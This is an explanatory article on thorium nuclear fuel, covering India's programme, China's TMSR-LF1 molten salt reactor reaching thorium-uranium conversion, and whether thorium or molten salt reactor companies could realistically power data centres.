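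The gas-cooled reactors relied on highly enriched uranium to start the reaction. Nobody would consider using it in a power plant today, because it can go straight into a bomb. The World Nuclear Association finds that with uranium enriched to less than 20%, thorium fuel isn't economic unless it stays in the reactor far longer than the metal tubes that hold the fuel in today's reactors allow.

Commercial operators never switched to thorium, mainly because uranium turned out to be plentiful and they already had the plants to process it. Changing fuel would also be slow, since each new type needs laboratory measurements, test irradiations and years of safety reviews. When the US Department of Energy compared fuel cycles in 2014, it put recycling of uranium and plutonium in the "most promising" group and thorium recycling one step below.

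### India's three stages

India has kept working on thorium because it has so much of it, about 846,000 tonnes, and little uranium. Its programme has three stages:

1. Reactors cooled with heavy water run on natural uranium and produce plutonium as a by-product.
2. Fast reactors run on that plutonium, breed more of it, and turn thorium into uranium-233.
3. Other reactors run on thorium and uranium-233, and breed enough to keep going.

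The order makes sense for a country that starts with little fissile material, but it means the country cannot use thorium on a large scale until it has a fleet of fast reactors.

India has so far used thorium only on a small scale. Its scientists have irradiated thorium in research reactors, separated the uranium-233 and used it to run KAMINI, a research reactor that produces 30 kW of heat. Its power reactors have used thorium bundles for years to even out the heat in new cores, and by 2005 they had irradiated 232 of these bundles without a failure. The bundles have provided useful experience with the material, although their purpose is to improve the start-up of uranium reactors.

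India planned a 300 MW reactor that would get about 75% of its power from thorium and start operating around 2022. By 2020, India had not announced a site or a construction schedule. More recently, its Department of Atomic Energy has stepped up research on thorium fuel, according to Power Magazine's *China’s Molten Salt Reactor Reaches Thorium-Uranium Conversion Milestone*.

### China's 2 MW reactor

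The most important recent result comes from TMSR-LF1, a molten salt reactor in the desert of Gansu Province. It produces 2 MW of heat, which would make less than 1 MW of electricity. The Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, started the programme behind it in 2011. China had tried to develop a thorium molten salt reactor in the 1970s, but it lacked the industry to build one and chose pressurised water reactors instead.

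Most of the dates below come from World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel* and from 郭 and 许's (2026) profile of the institute's director, Dai Zhimin, *从零起步 他在“无人区”拓荒未来核能*.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2018 | Construction starts |
| August 2021 | Builders reportedly finish, three years early |
| June 2023 | Regulator grants an operating licence |
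| 11 October 2023 | First chain reaction |
| 17 June 2024 | Full power |
| October 2024 | Operators add thorium |
| 1 November 2025 | Institute announces conversion of thorium to uranium |
| August 2026 | Reactor running at full power |

In the summer of 2023, just before the first fuelling, salt froze in a pipe and blocked it. Dai's team spent hours at a time in a 45°C equipment room before clearing the blockage with a backup plan. To add the thorium, they sent 33 capsules down a pipe more than ten metres long into the hot core. Oak Ridge had accidentally dropped capsules into its reactor during similar work, so the team fitted a mechanical interlock and a second barrier. All 33 capsules arrived safely.

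The team measured protactinium-233 after adding the thorium, according to Wu and Li's *China becomes first to transmute thorium into uranium for nuclear fission*. This is good evidence of conversion because protactinium-233 decays within months, so it must have formed recently, and in this reactor it could only have come from thorium that had absorbed a neutron. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Achieves Thorium-uranium Nuclear Fuel Conversion in Molten-salt Reactor* (2025) says the result confirms that using thorium in a molten salt reactor is technically feasible. In August 2026 China's National Energy Administration described the reactor as the only operating one of its kind with thorium in its fuel, 钛媒体's *中国商用钠冷快堆CFR1000完成标准设计* reports.

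But conversion is a much smaller achievement than breeding. TMSR-LF1 holds about 50 kg of thorium and gets most of its power from uranium enriched to just under 20%. Its conversion ratio is about 0.1, so it makes about one new fissile nucleus for every ten it uses. In a year at full power, it would use roughly 0.9 kg of uranium-235 and make about 90 grams of new fissile material. Some of that is probably plutonium made from the uranium-238 in the fuel. Even if all 90 grams were uranium-233, the reactor would have converted less than 0.2% of its thorium.

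A ratio of 0.1 is reasonable for a small test reactor, where many neutrons escape and there is little thorium to catch them. But nobody has yet shown a molten salt reactor making as much fuel as it uses. To do that, China will need a larger core with much more thorium, and probably a plant that cleans the salt while the reactor runs. That plant would have to handle some of the most radioactive liquid anywhere.

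### What is still missing

Power Magazine noted that the institute released no detailed technical data when it announced the conversion. The 0.1 appears to be a design value, so outsiders can't tell how much uranium-233 the reactor has actually made or how much of that has split. 愛傳媒 reports that the reactor generated electricity in December 2023 but doesn't say how much. The programme's culture may be part of the reason for the lack of data, because Dai and his predecessor set an early rule that the team would publish no papers and apply for no awards, so that everyone could concentrate on building the reactor. The rule may have helped them finish early, but it makes their results hard for others to check.

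Corrosion is the other large unknown. A commercial plant's pipes and vessel would have to last for decades at 600–700°C, exposed to radiation and to salt that accumulates fission products. The Chinese team has developed a nickel alloy called GH3535 and says that better materials have greatly reduced corrosion. But TMSR-LF1 first sustained a chain reaction just over three years ago, and the Oak Ridge experiment ran for about four years, so neither could show what happens after thirty years. Laboratory tests can speed up some kinds of damage, but they can't easily reproduce decades of combined exposure to heat, radiation and a changing mixture of fission products.

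China plans to learn more by building larger reactors. The first is a 10 MW research reactor beside TMSR-LF1, due by 2029 according to one report that Power Magazine could not verify. A demonstration plant of about 100 MW is planned by around 2035. World Nuclear News lists the 100 MW as heat output, which would mean only 40 to 45 MW of electricity. The programme took twelve years to reach its first chain reaction, and it now has about nine to build a reactor 50 times as powerful as TMSR-LF1. Its designers will have at most a few years of results from the 10 MW reactor to guide them.

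## Could thorium reactors supply data centres?

Three companies that develop molten salt reactors have agreements with data centre owners, covering up to 5 GW in total. Kairos plans to supply Google, Terrestrial Energy is looking for sites with the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms, and the French company Stellaria has a pre-order from Equinix, which operates more than 270 data centres. All three reactor companies plan to use uranium or plutonium rather than thorium. Most companies that plan to use thorium are at an earlier stage.

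### The advocates' case

In *Forget orbital data centers*, the aerospace engineer Ajay Kothari (2026) accepts that people living near data centres have legitimate worries about electricity prices, water and safety. He thinks thorium molten salt reactors would deal with all three. They would run on a metal that is plentiful in the United States, they wouldn't need to be beside a river, and they could supply cheap power to nearby towns as well as the data centre.

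Developers also give engineering reasons for using thorium reactors. Copenhagen Atomics, a Danish company, is designing one that produces 100 MW of heat and fits in a 40-foot shipping container. Its molten salt stays at atmospheric pressure, so the reactor doesn't need the thick steel vessel of a water-cooled one and can't cause a high-pressure steam explosion. The salt reaches about 600°C, hot enough to turn 42% of the heat into electricity, compared with about a third in today's reactors. The company wants each assembly line to produce at least one reactor a day. At one a day, a line would add 15 GW of electrical capacity a year, nearly as much as the IEA expects all small reactors for data centres to provide by 2035. Twenty-four of these reactors, plus spares, could run a 1 GW site with no grid connection.

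If all of that came true, developers would have little reason to burn gas on site.

Kothari's fuel figures are reasonable. He puts American thorium at 600,000 tons, enough for all the country's electricity and heat for 400 to 500 years. At one tonne per gigawatt-year, that much thorium would cover present electricity use alone for about 1,300 years, assuming perfect breeding and recycling. He is also about right that thorium is 500 times as abundant as uranium-235, but a uranium breeder could use the rest of the uranium too, which would cut thorium's advantage to three- or fourfold.

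The water argument is partly right. For each gigawatt of electricity, a reactor with an efficiency of 33% has to get rid of 2 GW of heat, compared with 1.2 GW for one with an efficiency of 45%. Removing all that heat by evaporation would take about 73,000 tonnes of water a day for the first reactor and 44,000 for the second. A hotter reactor also loses less output with air cooling. However, water-cooled reactors don't have to be near a river or the sea either. Palo Verde, one of the largest American nuclear plants, is in the Arizona desert and uses treated sewage for cooling. The data centre also needs its own cooling, whatever powers it.

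Copenhagen Atomics' price is harder to believe. The company asks $50 million for each reactor, plus $2 million a year for fuel and replacement parts. Over 50 years, the payments come to about 0.9 cents per kWh, but that ignores the cost of capital. If investors need 8% a year on the $50 million, as in the Vogtle example, the total rises to $6 million a year, including fuel and parts, or 1.8 cents per kWh. The company's target for the full price of electricity is below 2 cents. That leaves less than 0.2 cents for the steam turbines, buildings, radiation shields, licences, staff, waste and decommissioning, all of which the customer pays for. At Vogtle, fuel and staff alone cost roughly 3 cents per kWh.

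Data centre operators could afford several times the target price, so the reactor could still find buyers if it proved much more expensive than planned. Its price matters less than whether it works and when it becomes available.

### Which projects would use thorium

The table covers the two new molten salt agreements and four companies that plan to use thorium.

| Company | Planned fuel | Link to data centres | Stage |
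| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrestrial Energy | Uranium enriched to under 5% | Non-binding memorandum with Riot for up to 4 GW | In talks with the regulator before applying for a permit |
| Stellaria | Plutonium and other heavy elements from used fuel, with depleted uranium | 500 MW pre-order from Equinix, from 2035 | Has applied to build a 100 kW experiment |
| Copenhagen Atomics | Thorium, with uranium to start | Names data centres as a market | Has built prototypes without a chain reaction |
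| Flibe Energy | Thorium and uranium-233 | None known | Design |
| Ampera | Thorium in solid particles | Names data centres as a market | Has asked to begin talks with the regulator |
| Clean Core | Solid thorium mixed with enriched uranium | None known | Has tested fuel samples in a reactor |

**Terrestrial Energy** has the largest agreement, at 4 GW, and probably the least binding. BeBeez's *Riot Platforms inks MoU with Terrestrial Energy to explore SMR colocation opportunities* (2026) describes a non-binding memorandum under which Terrestrial and Riot will assess sites in Texas, Kentucky and elsewhere. The full 4 GW would take ten of Terrestrial's 392 MW plants and is more than twice the power capacity of Riot's two Texas sites. The companies gave no timeline for a reactor when they announced the deal in May 2026, according to WKMS (2026), a Kentucky radio station.

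Terrestrial presents its uranium fuel as an advantage. Its chief executive, Simon Irish, told POWER that uranium enriched to less than 5% is already on sale in the quantities a fleet of reactors would need. Switching to thorium would give up part of that advantage.

The company's plans at Texas A&M University are more concrete. In June 2026 it signed a ground lease for about 77 acres, according to the Texas A&M University System's *America’s Nuclear Energy Race Accelerates at Texas A&M-RELLIS* (2026), though it still has to finish studying the site. The company has been in talks with the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, since 2019.

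World Nuclear News' *Latest Terrestrial Energy topical report submission could lead to faster deployment* (2026) reports that Terrestrial Energy has asked the NRC to agree that the steam and electrical half of its plant is an ordinary industrial project. A customer could then build that half first and heat it with natural gas until the reactor gets its licence. A data centre might get power years earlier this way, but that power would come from gas, and the customer would be left with a gas plant if the reactor were never built.

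**Stellaria** has a somewhat firmer deal. Equinix announced a pre-order for 500 MW of electricity in August 2025, and that November it reserved the first capacity from Stellaria's first commercial reactor. World Nuclear News' *Equinix signs up for power from first Stellaria reactor* lists thorium among the fuels the reactor could use. But CEA's *Stellaria, an advanced molten salt reactor for combined heat and power* (2025) gives the actual plan as plutonium and other heavy elements recycled from used fuel, with depleted uranium. (The CEA is the French atomic energy agency, which helped to found the company.)

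It isn't clear whether the 500 MW Equinix has ordered is electricity or heat. Its French managing director said each reactor generates 250 MW of electricity, which would make the order two reactors. But Nuclear Engineering International's *Stellaria advances molten salt prototype* gives 250 MW as each reactor's heat output and 110 MW as its electrical output, so 500 MW of electricity would take five reactors. Stellaria plans to install its reactors in pairs, so the 500 MW may be the heat output of one pair, which would generate only 220 MW of electricity.

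Stellaria still has a lot to do by 2035. It plans to start a 100 kW experiment called Alvin in 2030, then build a 10 MW prototype, then the commercial reactor. Its dates have already slipped. In March 2024, Orano's *France 2030* gave 2033 for the demonstration reactor. By July 2026, the company had raised €23 million from investors and €10 million from the French government (Dalton, 2026, *Advanced Nuclear Company Unveils Generation IV Reactor Project For Southern France*). For comparison, X-energy has raised $700 million and hasn't started building its first power plant.

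Copenhagen Atomics is the most active of the companies that want to breed fuel from thorium in molten salt. It has built two full-size prototypes to test pumps and pipes, and is working on a third. Its first chain reaction is due in 2028 at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss national laboratory. *Development update 2024*, a set of slides by its chief technology officer (Stubsgaard, 2024), describes a one-month test at 1 MW of heat. The reactor would hold 500 litres of salt containing uranium enriched to 4.95%, next to 3,000 litres of thorium salt. The enriched uranium would therefore supply practically all the heat. Thorium first becomes protactinium, which decays into uranium-233 with a half-life of 27 days, so about half the protactinium formed on the first day would remain at the end of the test.

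In 2024 Copenhagen Atomics planned to finish the test and let the reactor cool during 2027, so the schedule has slipped by about a year. It still expects to sell 100 MW reactors in the early 2030s. Its latest agreement, from December 2026, is to share experience and some test data with the IAEA, but this isn't binding either (World Nuclear News, *Copenhagen Atomics, IAEA agree molten salt reactor cooperation*, 2026).

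**Flibe Energy**, an Alabama company that the former NASA engineer Kirk Sorensen founded in 2011, has the design closest to Oak Ridge's old breeder. One salt would carry uranium-233 through the core, and a second salt around it would hold thorium. A chemical plant would move the uranium formed in the second salt to the first. Of the thorium designs, this one would gain most from thorium's ability to breed with slow neutrons, but it also relies most on chemical processing that nobody has run beside a working power reactor.

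### From 2 MW to a gigawatt

A reactor that turns 45% of its heat into electricity would have to produce about 2.2 GW of heat to supply a data centre that draws 1 GW. That is about 1,100 times the 2 MW produced by China's TMSR-LF1, the only operating molten salt reactor with thorium in its fuel. An efficiency of 45% is reasonable for a molten salt reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Terrestrial Energy and Texas A&M reach agreement on reactor siting* (2026), Terrestrial's design would turn 882 MW of heat into 392 MW of electricity, which is an efficiency of 44%.

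The table shows how many reactors of each size a 1 GW data centre would need, not counting spares. It assumes that the sizes given for the Chinese reactors are their heat output.

| Reactor | Date | Heat | Number for 1 GW of electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TMSR-LF1 | Running | 2 MW | 1,100 |
| China's next research reactor | 2029 | 10 MW | 220 |
| China's demonstration plant | Around 2035 | 100 MW | 22 |
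| Copenhagen Atomics' commercial reactor | Early 2030s | 100 MW | 24 |

If China's 100 MW figure refers to electricity, ten demonstration plants would be enough. Either way, a site could use many small reactors instead of one giant one. But developers first have to show that a small reactor can run for years without corroding, and manufacturers have to learn to make it in a factory. Copenhagen Atomics plans to go straight from a one-month test at 1 MW to selling 100 MW reactors, while China and Stellaria each plan a reactor of intermediate size.

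Other molten salt projects are also small. Wiseman (2026), in *Molten Salt Nuclear Reactors Reach U.S. Milestone, Continue Global Progress*, reports that the research firm Industrial Info Resources was tracking four molten salt reactors, in France, the Czech Republic and Texas. Their combined capacity is 42 MW, about a seventh of what the cluster of 100,000 chips needs. The firm's list leaves out China's reactors and Terrestrial's planned plant.

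Data centres are also built much faster than reactors. A company that starts building one in early 2027 will usually open it in 2029 or 2030, at least five years before China's demonstration plant is due. By 2035 the company could have built three, one after another, and replaced the chips in the first.

Even if the demonstration plant opens on time in 2035, the first commercial plant might not open until 2042. This assumes that customers wait for two years of operating results before ordering, and that construction then takes five years, about as long as TerraPower expects for its first plant. Customers could order before seeing the results, as Meta has done with TerraPower, if they accept the risk of repeating the demonstration plant's faults.

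### Is fuel what data centres are short of?

Thorium's main attraction is its abundance, but even free fuel would save a data centre little. Raw uranium makes up only about 5% to 10% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. In the earlier example, a site with 1 GW of IT power draws 1.2 GW including cooling and electrical losses. At 12 cents per kWh, it spends $1.3 billion a year on electricity, out of total costs of $10.5 billion. If the power were nuclear and the uranium free, the site would save at most $130 million a year, or about 1% of its total costs.

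Copenhagen Atomics puts its raw fuel cost at about $2.22 per GWh of heat, compared with $2,000 to $8,000 for uranium fuel. The first figure covers only raw material, while the uranium figure also includes enrichment and manufacturing. Even with those steps included, uranium fuel at the low end of the range costs only 0.6 cents per kWh of electricity.

Data centre developers are waiting for grid connections, transformers, turbines and new power plants, not for uranium. A thorium plant would still need transformers and steam turbines, and it would need a grid connection for backup unless it had plenty of spare reactors. It would also need several other things that are in short supply.

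Fuel salt is one of them. Enrichment plants deliver uranium hexafluoride. Manufacturers have to convert it to uranium tetrafluoride, mix it with other fluorides, and keep out oxygen and moisture, which contaminate the salt. Adam Burak writes in Nuclear News (2026) that the United States needs factories to make salts from uranium and thorium, and "a source of thorium". Kothari's 600,000 tons of thorium are still in the ground. Ampera, an American company, has set up an Australian subsidiary to buy thorium there. For salts that contain lithium, manufacturers also need nearly pure lithium-7, which Western buyers have mostly got from Russia and China.

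Work on fuel salt production has started in Europe. In November 2026 Copenhagen Atomics signed a memorandum with the enrichment company Urenco to build a plant in Copenhagen that makes the tetrafluoride. World Nuclear News' *Copenhagen Atomics to build deconversion facility* (2026) reports that the company plans to make fuel salt by the tonne, for itself and other developers, and that the company describes the plant as the first of its kind in the world. Terrestrial has a contract for a pilot fuel plant in England, and Orano, a French nuclear fuel company, has been developing a supply for Stellaria. These projects all start with uranium or plutonium, but the experience should also help anyone who later wants to make thorium salt.

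Start-up fuel is a harder problem for a large fleet. Oak Ridge's 1 GW design calls for 1.5 tonnes of uranium-233, about as much as American plants have ever recovered from thorium fuel, and the government has been diluting some of what remains to dispose of it. Breeding more would be slow. At that design's rate, 1 GW of reactors in 2035 could breed enough fuel to start only one more gigawatt by 2060. A faster expansion would need enriched uranium or plutonium, so for decades a growing thorium industry would depend on the same enrichment plants as uranium reactors.

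Regulators also have very little experience with liquid fuel. In the summer of 2026 the US Department of Energy approved a safety design agreement for a 1 MW reactor that Natura Resources plans to build at a Texas university. Wiseman reports that the agreement was the department's first for a molten salt reactor. It settles how Natura will show that its design is safe, so it comes well before permission to run the reactor.

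One unsolved problem is how to check that nobody has stolen fuel. Inspectors can count solid fuel assemblies, but they have to estimate how much uranium-233 is dissolved in a moving liquid. If a reactor holds 1.5 tonnes of uranium-233, an error of 1% is 15 kg, which could be enough for a bomb. Inspectors can also use cameras, seals and radiation monitors, but they would have to work out new procedures, and a company hoping to open dozens of sites would need those procedures approved.

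### Would solid thorium fuel come sooner?

Thorium can also go into solid fuel for existing reactors, which would avoid the problems of molten salt and most of the construction.

Clean Core Thorium Energy, a Chicago company, has gone furthest with this approach. It mixes thorium with HALEU, uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, and puts the mixture into bundles shaped like those in today's heavy-water reactors, most of which are in Canada and India. The company hopes to get about eight times as much heat from each tonne as ordinary fuel gives in those reactors, which would mean fewer bundles to make, handle and store as waste.

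In 2024 Clean Core began irradiating small samples in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, where fuel can undergo several years' worth of wear in a much shorter time. Several steps remain before an operator could use the fuel routinely:

1. Scientists cut open the irradiated samples and check for swelling, cracks and leaked gas.
2. An operator runs a few full-size bundles in a power reactor.
3. The national regulator reviews how a core full of the new fuel would behave in an accident.
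4. A manufacturer builds a production line and finds a steady supply of HALEU.

None of this needs a new kind of reactor, so solid fuel could plausibly reach a commercial plant before China's demonstration reactor opens. But the need for HALEU is a serious drawback. Most heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. Clean Core's fuel would make their owners depend on one of the scarcest materials in the nuclear industry, which Oklo, X-energy and TerraPower also want.

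Ampera plans to use solid fuel, with thorium in coated particles, in a factory-built microreactor rather than in existing reactors. It offers the microreactor to data centres, ships and the armed forces. World Nuclear News' *Australian thorium to fuel Ampera energy system* (2026) describes the reactor as subcritical, which means it can't sustain a chain reaction alone and needs a constant supply of neutrons from outside. This makes it safer, because the reaction dies out when the supply stops.

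However, the reactor would need a strong neutron source. Fission produces about 8 × 10¹⁶ neutrons a second for each megawatt of heat. If every 100 neutrons in the core lead to 98 new ones, the source has to supply the missing 2%, or 1.6 × 10¹⁵ a second per megawatt. Compact neutron generators have reached roughly 5 × 10¹³ a second, about a thirtieth of what one megawatt would require. A reactor running closer to a self-sustaining reaction could use a weaker source but would have a smaller safety margin. Like any thorium reactor, this one would also need some other fuel to start with.

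Clean Core's approach avoids those difficulties, but it wouldn't do much for data centres. The United States has no heavy-water power reactors, and fuel for the water-cooled reactors it does have would need separate tests and approvals. Thorium oxide's high melting point might let some plants raise their output slightly, if their turbines and cooling systems could handle it. Otherwise, switching a 700 MW reactor to thorium adds no electricity to the grid.
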